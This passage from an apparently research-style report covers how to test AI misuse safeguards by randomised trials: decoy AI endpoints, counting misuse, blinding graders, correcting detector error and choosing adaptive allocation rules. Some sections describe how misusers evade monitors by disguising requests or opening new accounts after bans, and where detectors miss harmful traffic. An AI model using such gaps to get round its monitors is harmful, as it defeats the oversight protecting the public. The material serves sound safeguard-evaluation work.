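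The developer should therefore estimate the extra harm before starting. If the control group has 1,000 accounts and its success rate is 10 percentage points higher than the treatment group's, about 100 more accounts will obtain prohibited help. If that help is a batch of fake product reviews, the damage is limited and partly reversible. But if each success has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, 100 extra successes mean one expected death, which no developer could justify for a better estimate of the safeguard's effect.

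That rules out withholding an available and probably effective safeguard against help with mass-casualty weapons, child sexual abuse material, serious attacks on critical infrastructure or plans to hurt an identifiable person. Suitable subjects for a trial include spam, scraping, fake reviews and perhaps crude scams that banks and email providers could still stop.

For more serious harms, a developer can run the trial on a milder proxy. For legal and ethical reasons, an earlier trial by Prichard and colleagues used "barely legal" pornography, which is lawful, as a stand-in for abuse material. The result applies to the more serious harm only if people seeking abuse material respond similarly, which the proxy trial can't establish.

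The case for a control group is stronger when the developer can't yet give everyone the safeguard. If human reviewers can handle only half the flagged accounts, the rest have to go unreviewed, and choosing at random is at least as fair as most alternatives. But reviewers should take the most dangerous requests first and leave them out of the trial.

A response-adaptive trial still needs an acceptable control condition, because its first stage usually splits accounts evenly, before anyone has results to act on.

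### Consent and privacy

Asking attackers for informed consent would defeat the purpose, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Prichard and colleagues observed visitors covertly, with approval from a university ethics committee, on the grounds that the research benefited the public and carried a low risk of distress. They recruited no one under 18 and collected only an internet address for each participant, which they stored separately and securely.

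Because of this restraint, the researchers couldn't confirm participants' ages and could only guess why six of the 102 people in the control group never reached the fake site's front page. They also removed repeated addresses to avoid counting anyone twice, which may have excluded different people who shared a connection.

An AI developer, by contrast, already holds far more personal information, including conversations on private subjects, and would have to use some of the most identifying parts of it to link accounts. To protect users' privacy, the team that already investigates abuse could do the linking and give the trial's analysts only a code for each cluster. The trial would have to leave out business customers whose contracts prevent the developer from keeping their conversations.

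The detector will also enrol some legitimate users by mistake. Terms of service may permit product experiments, but accepting them isn't informed consent to a particular trial. The developer could publish a general notice that it tests safeguards by random assignment, seek outside ethical review, and give wrongly blocked users a quick way to appeal.

### What decoy AI endpoints attract

Decoys with no model behind them avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody can get harmful help from them and no customers depend on them. Several groups have put such decoys online, but none reports a randomised trial of a safeguard.

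Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) give the most detailed account in *OllamaDrama*. They ran two versions of a decoy that imitated Ollama, a program that runs openly available models on the user's own machine and doesn't require a login by default. The simpler version gave fixed replies, while the other kept track of a visitor's session and could do basic sums or repeat a word on request. They ran one copy of each version on a commercial cloud and another on a university network.

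Over 84 days from late June 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 source addresses. About 79% of the interactions were only requests for information about the software or the available models. Most of the prompts were simple tests, such as multiplying two numbers, probably to check that a model was answering. The real attacks included attempts to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software, but they were aimed more at the server than at getting prohibited answers.

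Elzer and colleagues classed only 19 of the prompts the decoys received as toxic, or about one in 2,900. One of the 19 asked for a methamphetamine recipe. Even if every toxic prompt came from a different person, these four decoys would need more than nine years to collect the 778 participants in the worked example above.

The choice of unit also affects the result. The more realistic decoy received 57% fewer interactions than the simple one, but from 3% more source addresses, so an analyst who counted only interactions would conclude that realism put visitors off. A few very busy sources explain the gap. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of all the traffic in the study, while the median address sent two or three.

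Other decoys attracted similar traffic. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counted 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs*, two addresses sent 80,469 of them over 11 days, asking harmless questions such as how many states there are in the United States. If one operator controlled both addresses, those sessions amount to one participant. GreyNoise attributed the other main campaign to security researchers or bug hunters. Zenity Labs ran decoys of four kinds of AI software between February and June 2026 and recorded roughly 60,000 requests from 235 addresses that only checked whether a server was working.

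These visitors differ from the account holders of a commercial model in ways that would change the result of a trial. Most are automated programs searching for any unprotected server, perhaps to use its computing power for free, and they move on to the next address if blocked. An account holder has chosen a particular service and may have paid for it and built up a history there, so a warning or ban threatens them with a loss. People who attack a commercial model's safeguards may also want something that open models can't give them, since anyone content with an open model can download a version that no longer refuses requests. Visitors to the *OllamaDrama* decoys tried to do this 501 times.

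Decoys also have almost no legitimate users, so they can't show how often a safeguard wrongly blocks people. They are better suited to a rehearsal, where a developer could check that the assignment software works, that the stages run on time and that the analysis still works when one source sends a fifth of the traffic.

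## Measuring misuse when the safeguard changes what can be seen

Once accounts are assigned to groups, the developer has to count the misuse in each group. The honeypot researchers only had to count logins. On a deployed model, someone has to find the misuse among ordinary traffic, and the safeguard can change how much of it they find.

### Four outcomes

A developer could count misuse attempts, blocked attempts, successful misuse or harm in the world. The recorded number for any of these can fall even if the safeguard prevented nothing.

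| Outcome | How the recorded number can fall with nothing prevented |
|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | Users disguise their requests, or move to accounts that the developer has not linked to them |
| Blocked attempts | Users find wording that the safeguard misses |
| Successful misuse | The grader fails to recognise a disguised answer, or users get the same help from another provider |
| Harm in the world | Victims do not report it, or nobody traces it back to the model |

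Blocked attempts are the easiest outcome to count but the least informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, with some friction for benign users. The increase could mean that the safeguards stop far more misuse, that they stop more legitimate work, or that people ask again after each refusal. A blocked user may also still get useful information. The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests in which requests triggered safeguards on all four AI platforms, yet the testers still obtained usable information.

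A good safeguard can increase the number of misuse attempts, because someone who would have succeeded with one request may now send five and fail each time. Counting the accounts that attempt misuse, rather than their requests, keeps these retries from inflating the measure.

Successful misuse is usually the best main outcome for a trial, but the developer has to decide how much help counts as success. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and had language models write a list of criteria for each question to measure it. If the unguarded answer meets 20 criteria, an answer must meet at least ten to count as a success. A safeguard that trimmed every answer from 11 criteria to nine would therefore cut the measured success rate from 100% to zero while barely changing the help people got. Reporting the average score alongside the success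 rate would show how small the change was.

A request that the model does not refuse is not necessarily a successful misuse either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. That figure includes "soft" refusals, where the model replies without really answering. SecureBio had noted that an earlier model's non-refusals varied substantially in risk, so the other 17.1% is not a rate of successful misuse.

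Harm in the world matters most, but a developer rarely learns whether a scam message deceived anyone. When a safeguard drives misusers to another provider, it lowers attempted and successful misuse on the developer's own service without reducing the harm.

### What developers have measured in real traffic

The most direct figures on prevalence come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade replies in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, about 16 replies per 100,000 broke the policy on violent wrongdoing and about 11 broke the one on non-violent wrongdoing. For GPT-5, the first model in the series, the figures were 35 and 31.

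These rates count only harmful replies, so they leave out every attempt that the model refused. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Somebody planning misuse has good reason to choose a temporary chat or withhold that agreement, so the true rate may be higher.

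Small changes in method can affect the measured rate of misuse as much as a safeguard does. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a simulation run before release put harassment at about 47 per 100,000 replies from the model alone. OpenAI expected a lower rate in real use, where other safeguards would also act, but Williams and colleagues measured real use and found 63. The safeguards probably did not increase harassment. More likely, the simulation differed from the real service in some other way. This is a good reason to compare two randomised groups that the developer measures in the same way over the same period.

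Counts of banned accounts are even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about ten times the 1.1 million that Anthropic (2025) reported for the second half of 2024. Misuse may have grown, but the number of users and the company's ability to detect misuse may have grown too. The newer report also lists more grounds for a ban, including using the service from an unsupported region. Anthropic overturned 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed, or about 11%. This rate doesn't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed and wrongly banned people probably appeal more often.

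Published figures on detection come from test sets. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system had a recall (the share of misuse that a detector finds) of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Recall also depends heavily on the detector. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares two detectors, each set to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions. The one that reads the model's internal activations caught 93.1% of harmful material, and the one that reads the text caught 72.7%. Recall in live traffic is much harder to measure, because the developer would have to find the misuse that its detector missed.

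### How unequal detection creates an effect

Suppose a trial has 100,000 accounts in each group, and exactly 1.0% of each group obtains prohibited help. The safeguard does not reduce misuse, but users who run into it start to disguise their requests. The developer's detector finds 60% of the misuse in the control group and 30% in the safeguard group.

| | Control group | Safeguard group |
|---|---|---|
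| Accounts that misuse the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 60% | 30% |
| Accounts detected | 600 | 300 |
| Misuse rate the trial reports | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The 50% reduction estimated in the trial did not occur. The difference of 300 accounts is about ten standard errors, so it would be statistically significant on any ordinary test. Enrolling more accounts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

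A safeguard can make misuse harder to detect even when users don't disguise it. If the safeguard blocks a request before the model replies, the detector has only the request to judge. For cybersecurity, OpenAI lists a recall of 74.9% for prompts and 80.6% overall, which suggests that its monitor misses more when it has less to read. A ban has a similar effect because it ends a conversation that might have made the user's purpose clear.

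The bias can also make an effective safeguard look ineffective. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more and lets the monitoring system examine more context. Suppose a developer tested a similar package that cut true misuse from 1.0% to 0.5% and raised the monitoring system's recall from 40% to 80%. Measured misuse would be 0.4% in both groups.

### Grading without knowing the group

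Developers should not use a safeguard to measure its own effect. If a classifier blocks everything it detects as misuse, any misuse that gets through is misuse it failed to detect. A developer who then uses the same classifier to look for successful misuse will find almost none in the safeguard group, even if there is a lot.

In one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged it at any point in the model's reply. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. An attacker could already have read the useful part before the flag. In a trial, this rule would allow an attack in the safeguard group to be recorded as a failure because it was flagged, which couldn't happen in the control group.

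The developer should therefore use a separate grader that judges only what the user asked for and received. To hide each account's group from the grader, the developer can remove the safeguard's scores and replace every warning or block notice with the same neutral marker. Some clues will remain, such as conversations that end abruptly. The developer can check how well the blinding worked by asking the grader to guess each account's group. If it worked and the two groups are the same size, the grader should be right about half the time.

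A grader from the same company may still miss the same misuse as the safeguard. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies and acknowledged that it might be "marking its own homework". When they repeated the ranking with a second OpenAI model, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order, but this agreement doesn't rule out a preference shared by both judges.

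Independence and blinding remove bias from the grader's judgement, but they don't reveal requests that users have hidden well. A blind grader that finds 60% of plain misuse and 30% of disguised misuse would produce the same false result as in the table. Grading also can't correct for misuse that never reaches the grader, as happens when a developer grades only the accounts its detector has flagged.

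### Auditing traffic that nobody flagged

To find out what the detector misses, the developer can closely examine a random sample of unflagged accounts from each group. In the example, 400 misusers remain among the control group's 99,400 unflagged accounts (0.40%) and 700 among the safeguard group's 99,700 (0.70%). An audit that found these rates would show that the apparent reduction in misuse was false.

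However, auditing 1,000 accounts per group would turn up only about four misusers in one and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the sample-size formula from the honeypot trial, the developer would need to audit about 13,000 accounts per group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Over 99% of those accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong, and auditing them would intrude on their privacy as well as take a lot of work. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise all the misuse they see. If disguised requests fool them too, the audit will understate the difference between the groups.

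The developer can reduce the work by auditing a larger share of the accounts that the detector scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to match the full population. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for very rare failures. But if the developer audits only 500 of 95,000 low-scoring accounts, each misuser it finds there represents 190 accounts, so one discovery or one mistake can change the estimate substantially.

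*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of written security rules for coding agents, illustrates how far human checks can move an automated estimate. A classifier estimated that 16.6% of the rules had a matching built-in control. The estimate fell to 4.4% after people labelled 180 examples, 60 from each of three classifier-defined groups. Most of the change came from a stricter standard for what counts as a match, so auditors need a precise definition of misuse before they start.

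Checking the detector's recall against outside reports takes less work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways of finding violations, automated detection and user reports. Suppose complaints from scam victims lead to 50 accounts in each group, and the detector had already flagged 30 of those in the control group but only 15 in the safeguard group. That would suggest a recall of 60% in the control group and 30% in the safeguard group. The check assumes that the reported accounts are typical, but scammers who attract complaints may be careless ones who are also easier to detect.

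### Correcting for known errors

With good estimates of the detector's errors, the developer can work back to the true rate of misuse. Let q be the share of accounts the detector flags, r its recall, and f the share of innocent accounts it flags by mistake. The flagged share combines detected misuse with mistakes:

q = m × r + (1 − m) × f

Solving for m, the true rate of misuse, gives:

m = (q − f) / (r − f)

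In the example, f is zero, so the corrected rates are 0.6%/0.6 and 0.3%/0.3, or 1.0% in each group. The correction removes the false reduction only because it uses a separate recall for each group. Using the same recall for both would leave the 50% reduction in place. Recall measured on a test set is also inadequate, because it comes from different traffic and doesn't measure how recall differs between the groups.

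The corrected result is only as precise as those estimates. If an audit shows that recall in the safeguard group is between 25% and 40%, the corrected rate is between 0.75% and 1.2%. Compared with 1.0% in the control group, that could mean anything from a 25% reduction in misuse to a 20% increase.

Mistaken flags cause more trouble when misuse is rare. If 1.0% of accounts are misusers, a detector that catches 93.1% of misusers and flags 5% of innocent accounts will flag about 5.9% of all accounts, and more than four in five of those flags will be wrong. If the developer believes that f, the share of innocent accounts flagged, is 4.5% instead of 5%, the formula gives a misuse rate of about 1.6% instead of 1.0%.

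Even identical detection errors in both groups can distort a comparison. Suppose the safeguard halves misuse, from 1.0% to 0.5% of accounts, and in each group the detector flags 60% of misusing accounts and 1% of innocent ones. It then flags 1.59% of the control group and about 1.30% of the safeguard group, so the uncorrected estimate is a 19% reduction instead of 50%.

### How bad outcome data mislead the allocation

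In a trial with fixed assignment odds, the developer can correct errors in the outcomes at the end, but a response-adaptive trial will already have used the uncorrected outcomes to decide who got the safeguard.

**Misclassified outcomes.** With the detection rates in the first example, any rule that favours the group with less recorded misuse will favour the useless safeguard. At 50:50 allocation, the detector finds misuse in 0.45% of all accounts. If the developer moves to 80:20, that falls to 0.36%, because more accounts are in the group where detection is poor. The trial then appears to have cut misuse by a fifth as it runs, while true misuse stays at 1.0%. Auditing each stage before changing the allocation would help, but the audits may be too small to give a clear answer in time.

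Bans create missing outcomes, and the safeguard's estimated effect depends on how the analyst counts them. Suppose each group contains 100 misusers, and 60 of those in the control group succeed. The safeguard bans 50 of its 100 after their first request, and 30 of the other 50 succeed. An analyst who drops the banned accounts as incomplete gets a success rate of 30 out of 50, or 60%, and concludes that the safeguard has no effect. Counting every banned user as having failed gives 30%. But if 20 of the banned users open new accounts and succeed there, the true rate is 50%. In a response-adaptive trial, the choice of how to count bans could change the odds of assigning later users to each group.

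Such choices have made a large difference in practice. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which tests whether AI models can recognise hazardous biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Leaving out these refusals or counting them as correct warnings changed the measured detection rate by a factor of about ten. In a safeguard trial, the developer should keep every assigned account in the analysis, follow banned users to any linked accounts it can find, and calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about those it cannot trace.

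Most of the research on response-adaptive allocation assumes that each patient's outcome is available before the next patient needs treatment (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*). A misuse trial would need the existing methods for relaxing that assumption, because review can delay outcomes. OpenAI, for instance, may send suspicious accounts for deeper automated review and sometimes for manual review.

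A delay does the most damage when it differs between groups. Suppose 10% of accounts in both groups succeed, but requests in the safeguard group are more often disguised and so take longer to review. By the interim analysis, reviewers have confirmed 80% of the successes in the control group and 40% of those in the safeguard group. The developer sees success rates of 8% and 4%, and raises the probability of assigning accounts to a safeguard that has made no difference. The same thing happens if the safeguard only slows people down, so that they succeed a week after the analysis instead of a week before it.

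Following every account for the same fixed period, long enough to include the review, prevents this error. With four weeks of follow-up, the allocation would use only accounts that had completed all four, even if reviewers had already confirmed successes among newer ones. The allocation would therefore adapt more slowly. In a trial that enrols 40 accounts a week for 20 weeks, the developer would have no usable outcomes for the first four weeks, and outcomes from the last 160 of the 800 accounts would arrive too late to influence the odds.

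## Choosing how the allocation responds to results

Once the developer has outcomes it can trust, it needs a rule that uses them to update the odds of assignment to each group. Highnam and colleagues favoured the group with more break-ins, but a developer testing a safeguard would usually rather prevent misuse than record it. It may also want the most precise estimate possible, and the split between groups that achieves this is rarely the one that protects the most people.

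### How many accounts the trial needs

Suppose 1.0% of accounts obtain prohibited help without the safeguard and 0.5% do so with it. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%. If a share w of the accounts goes to the control group, the total number needed is:

N = (zα + zβ)² × [p₀(1 − p₀)/w + p₁(1 − p₁)/(1 − w)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the misuse rate without the safeguard and p₁ is the rate with it. For these error rates, the squared sum is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. With an equal split, the term in square brackets is 0.02975 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so the trial needs about 9,340 accounts, or 4,670 per group. It would need more if some accounts were linked.

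If the rates were 1 and 0.5 in 10,000, the trial would need about 471,000 accounts per group. In both cases, though, it would record about 70 successful misuses, roughly 47 in the control group and 23 in the safeguard group. When misuse is rare, the precision of the trial depends almost entirely on how many misuses it records, so an adaptive rule has very little data to use. If the developer divides the trial into five equal stages, the first change to the odds will be based on about 14 misuses.

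### Allocating for precision

Neyman allocation is the split that estimates the difference between two rates most precisely for a given number of accounts. It sizes each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes:

control share = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) / [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))]

In the example, the square roots are 0.0995 for the control group and 0.0705 for the safeguard group, so 58.5% of accounts go to the control group. The trial then needs about 9,080 accounts, only 3% fewer than with an equal split.

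A yes-or-no outcome varies most when its probability is 50%. If both misuse rates are below 50%, Neyman allocation therefore favours the group with more misuse, which is the control group if the safeguard works. Robertson and colleagues describe the same conflict in medicine, where the most powerful split gives more patients the worse treatment when the success rates of two treatments add up to more than 100%.

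The best split also depends on how the developer expresses the effect, as Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *A historical note*. If the developer reports an odds ratio, which is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates when misuse is rare, the most precise split in this example is reversed, with 58.5% of accounts in the safeguard group instead of the control group. With either measure, the gain in precision over an equal split is small.

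A developer that wants examples of misuse, perhaps to train a better classifier, would also put more accounts in the control group. Weighting the split by the misuse rates, as the honeypot rule did, would put two thirds of the accounts in that group. The trial would need about 9,350 accounts, almost the same as with an equal split, and would record about 78 successful misuses instead of 70. But on a live model, each extra example means that somebody got harmful help, so decoys are a better way to collect them.

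### Thompson sampling

The best-known rule for protecting participants comes from a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The developer starts with a prior distribution for each group's misuse rate, which expresses its beliefs before the trial. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After each stage, the developer updates both distributions with the results. With a uniform prior, m misuses among n accounts give a beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and n − m + 1.

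To assign the next account, the software draws one random misuse rate from each group's distribution and puts the account in the group with the lower rate. An account's chance of getting the safeguard therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that the safeguard group has the lower misuse rate.

Suppose the first stage has 1,000 accounts in each group, with ten misuses in the control group and five in the safeguard group. The distributions are beta(11, 991) and beta(6, 996), and the probability that the safeguard group has the lower rate is about 90%. Thompson sampling would therefore assign about 90% of the next stage's accounts to the safeguard group, up from 50%. The difference would not be statistically significant in a conventional test, because five misuses is only about 1.3 standard errors.

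The rule can also shift accounts towards the worse group. With true misuse rates of 1.0% in the control group and 0.5% in the safeguard group, the safeguard group would have more misuses than the control group after about 7% of such first stages, and the developer would then send most new accounts to the control group. If the safeguard made no difference, the allocation odds after the first stage would still be more extreme than 75:25, in one direction or the other, about half the time.

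The prior also matters when there are few misuses. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one misuse and one innocent account to each group. This makes little difference when one group has ten misuses and the other has five. But at rates of 1 and 0.5 in 10,000, a stage with 10,000 accounts per group would produce about one misuse in the control group and perhaps none in the safeguard group, so the prior would carry as much weight as the data.

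### Damping the response

Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed a less volatile version in 2007. If P is the probability that the safeguard group has the lower misuse rate, an account's chance of getting the safeguard becomes:

Pᶜ / [Pᶜ + (1 − P)ᶜ]

Setting c to 1 gives Thompson sampling, and setting it to 0 gives an equal split. With P at 90% and c at 1/2, the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to their square root, 3 to 1, so the safeguard gets 75% of new accounts.

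In another version, c equals i/2n, where i is the number of accounts so far and n is the planned total, so c rises from 0 at the start of the trial to 1/2 at the end. The same evidence would move the split only to 55:45 after 2,000 of 10,000 accounts, when c is 0.1, and to 63:37 halfway through the trial. This version responds least at the start, when chance influences the results most.

### Minimising misuse at a fixed precision

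Thompson sampling takes no account of how precise the final estimate will be. William Rosenberger and colleagues approached the problem differently in 2001. They fixed the precision and asked which split would produce the fewest failures on the way to it. Counting successful misuse as failure, the answer is:

safeguard share = √(1 − p₁) / [√(1 − p₀) + √(1 − p₁)]

Each extra account in a group adds p misuses on average, and the group's outcomes have a variance of p(1 − p). The best group size is proportional to the square root of the ratio of this variance to the average number of misuses per account, which is √(p(1 − p)/p) = √(1 − p).

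With misuse rates of 1.0% in the control group and 0.5% in the safeguard group, the formula puts 50.06% of accounts in the safeguard group. When misuse is rare, the split that minimises misuse at a fixed precision is therefore almost equal. Accounts in the control group are about twice as likely to produce a misuse, but those misuses also provide information about the safeguard's effect.

The rule helps more when most participants succeed at misuse. Suppose a trial enrols only determined misusers, 90% of whom get help without the safeguard and 80% with it. The formula then puts 59% of accounts in the safeguard group. The trial needs about 385 accounts and results in 324 misuses, compared with 392 accounts and 334 misuses under an equal split. Neyman allocation also favours the safeguard group here, at 57%, because both misuse rates are above half. Favouring that group therefore improves precision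 as well as reducing misuse, but the rule still cuts misuses by only 3%.

Nobody knows the true rates in advance, so the developer must estimate them from the results so far. Feifang Hu and Li-Xin Zhang's version of the doubly adaptive biased coin design recalculates the target split from the latest estimates and corrects for past imbalance. If the target is 59% and the safeguard group has only 55% of the accounts so far, the next account has a more than 59% chance of joining it.

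### What each split costs

The table applies the sample-size formula to five constant splits, each with 80% power to detect a fall from 1.0% to 0.5%. The last column covers 32,800 accounts, the number the slowest trial needs, and assumes every account gets the safeguard as soon as the trial ends.

| Control : safeguard | Accounts in trial | Control accounts | Misuses in trial | Misuses over 32,800 accounts |
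|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 : 33 (collecting misuse) | 9,350 | 6,230 | 78 | 195 |
| 58.5 : 41.5 (Neyman) | 9,080 | 5,310 | 72 | 191 |
| 50 : 50 | 9,340 | 4,670 | 70 | 187 |
| 20 : 80 | 17,490 | 3,500 | 105 | 182 |
| 10 : 90 | 32,800 | 3,280 | 180 | 180 |

Moving the allocation from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of the safeguard makes the trial 3.5 times as long and prevents about seven misuses. The benefit is small because the trial still needs 3,280 controls, down from 4,670. Each control account adds 0.005 misuses on average compared with an account that has the safeguard, so the controls add 16 misuses instead of 23. However many accounts get the safeguard, the trial needs at least about 3,100 controls.

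The comparison favours the equal split in one respect, because it assumes that the trial detects the effect. With 80% power, one trial in five will miss it. If the developer then withheld the safeguard, there would be about 305 misuses over the 32,800 accounts, which raises the average across all such trials to 211. The 90:10 trial is equally likely to miss the effect, but it ends only when the period does, so the table doesn't include the misuse that would follow. A developer could avoid most of this extra misuse by keeping the safeguard after an inconclusive result, provided it does little harm to legitimate users.

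Delay does more harm if the trial covers only part of the service. Suppose 5,000 eligible accounts arrive each week, but the developer can grade outcomes for only 500 of them and leaves the rest without the safeguard until the trial ends. The equal split takes 19 weeks and the 90:10 split takes 66. The uneven split prevents seven misuses, but during the extra 47 weeks the accounts outside the trial would produce over 1,000 that the safeguard could have prevented.

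A response-adaptive trial would not use a 90:10 split from the start, so its figures would fall between those in these rows. But for a single safeguard against rare misuse, there is little reason in any row to move away from an equal split, and finishing the trial sooner does more to protect people than unequal allocation does.

### The first ECMO trial

Medical statisticians have argued about these trade-offs for decades, often citing a very small trial that Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in 1985. They compared conventional treatment for newborns with severe breathing failure against extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

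The ECMO researchers used the randomised play-the-winner rule. In its simplest form, the rule starts with an urn containing one ball for each treatment. Researchers draw a ball to assign each baby's treatment, then put it back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other. After one survival on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment, the urn holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, so the next baby has a 75% chance of ECMO.

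All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died. The rule did what its designers intended, since nearly every baby got what appeared to be the better treatment, but it left a control group of one, which is weak evidence for a life-or-death decision. If ECMO made no difference and one of the 12 babies would have died on either treatment, the chance that this baby was the single control would be about 8%. This simple calculation ignores how the odds of assignment changed during the trial.

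The controversy over this result prompted a second randomised trial, which James Ware reported in 1989. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, Ware accepted that concurrent controls throughout the trial would have given stronger evidence, but thought it wrong to keep randomising babies once the results strongly favoured ECMO. Robertson and colleagues describe that trial's randomisation as fixed. Both accounts are fair, because Ware's team randomised evenly at first and then gave every baby the treatment that was doing better.

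Researchers made little use of response-adaptive allocation for the next 20 years. One exception, a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule but began with a burn-in, a period of equal allocation that guaranteed a reasonable number of controls. More recent trials, such as I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP in pneumonia, have used rules closer to Thompson's.

### The case against adaptive allocation

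Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014) give the most detailed criticism in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*. Two of the three had proposed the damped rule, and Thall admits that he used such methods without fully understanding them. They simulated trials of up to 200 patients in which one treatment worked for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. Thompson sampling gave the better treatment to 66 more patients than the worse one on average. But in 14% of trials, the worse treatment went to over 20 more patients than the better one. In those trials, the better treatment looked poor early on by chance, and too few later patients received it to correct the estimate.

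Damping reduced this risk to 6.9% with c at 1/2 and to 2.8% with c rising through the trial. Starting with 20 patients on equal allocation lowered the risk to 8.4% without damping, 5.0% with c at 1/2 and 2.4% with c rising. Both changes also reduced the average advantage for patients.

A much larger figure of 43% often appears in this debate. It comes from Thall and colleagues' simulations of two treatments that each worked for 25% of patients, and it shows how often Thompson sampling can produce a large imbalance when the treatments are equally effective. Robertson and colleagues repeat it as the highest simulated chance of a large imbalance towards the inferior treatment, but neither treatment was inferior, so the imbalance gave no patient a worse treatment.

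The loss of power is a stronger objection to Thompson sampling. When the better treatment worked for 45% of patients, Thompson sampling identified it in 59% of trials, compared with 86% for equal allocation with the same stopping rule. Both designs involved checking the results after every patient, which produced far too many false positives. A third design, with equal allocation and only four planned analyses, also had 86% power, kept the false-positive rate at 5% and needed about as many patients on average as Thompson sampling (130 compared with 128).

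Judging by the average group sizes, about 75 patients in the Thompson trials would have had a treatment failure, compared with about 85 in the design with four analyses. But researchers using the Thompson design would miss the better treatment in 41% of trials instead of 14%, so more later patients would receive the worse one. Thall and colleagues conclude that most trials comparing treatments should keep the allocation odds fixed and allow early stopping at planned analyses. They also warn that adaptive allocation can add to bias in the estimated effect, especially if success rates drift.

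Their other example is a real trial of two chemotherapy regimens for sarcoma, which set separate odds for four subgroups of patients. Staff entered many patients' characteristics incorrectly. In one subgroup, the software put the chance of receiving the two-drug regimen at 96% when correct data would have put it at 52%. By luck, that regimen turned out to be better in every subgroup. A developer that set separate odds for new and established accounts, or for each country, would also risk getting the odds wrong through data errors.

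### The reply that results depend on the rule

Robertson and colleagues reply that critics have generalised from Thompson sampling and its close relatives. They simulated trials of 200 patients under a wider set of allocation rules, with the same success rates of 25% and 35% but no early stopping.

| Rule | Average surplus on the better treatment | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients | Average successes |
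|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Damped, c = 1/2 | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Damped, c rising to 1/2 | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Randomised play-the-winner | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Fewest failures at fixed precision | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |

The table supports their point about imbalance. Even the urn rule from the ECMO trial rarely assigns many more patients to the worse treatment when there are 200 patients instead of 12. But the rules that avoid this risk produce only one extra success in 200 patients. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 70 successes, so Thompson sampling achieves half of the possible gain and the safest rules achieve a tenth.

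Zhu and colleagues make a stronger claim for the rule that minimises failures. Three of them wrote a letter in 2011 that was not published until 2026. In it, they compare designs at 80% power, so that no design looks better just because it is less precise. With success rates of 20% and 35%, equal allocation needed 219 patients and had 159 failures. Their rule needed 210 patients and had 150 failures. A fixed 2:1 split in favour of the better treatment did worse than both, with 240 patients and 168 failures.

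The reduction of nine patients is larger than the theory predicts. The adaptive rule put 43% of patients in the control group on average. By the sample-size formula, that split should require about one fewer patient and lead to about three fewer failures than an equal split. Random variation between simulations, or the behaviour of the test in small samples, may explain the rest. The comparison shows that an adaptive rule need not reduce power, but it is weak evidence that one can noticeably increase it.

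Both sides in this dispute mostly study treatments that succeed in 20% to 65% of patients. In a safeguard trial with misuse rates near 1%, far outside that range, the rule that Zhu and colleagues favour is almost the same as equal allocation. Their reply rebuts the general claim that adaptive allocation wastes information, but it gives a developer studying rare misuse no reason to adopt adaptive allocation.

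### Rules that adapt only when there is enough to gain

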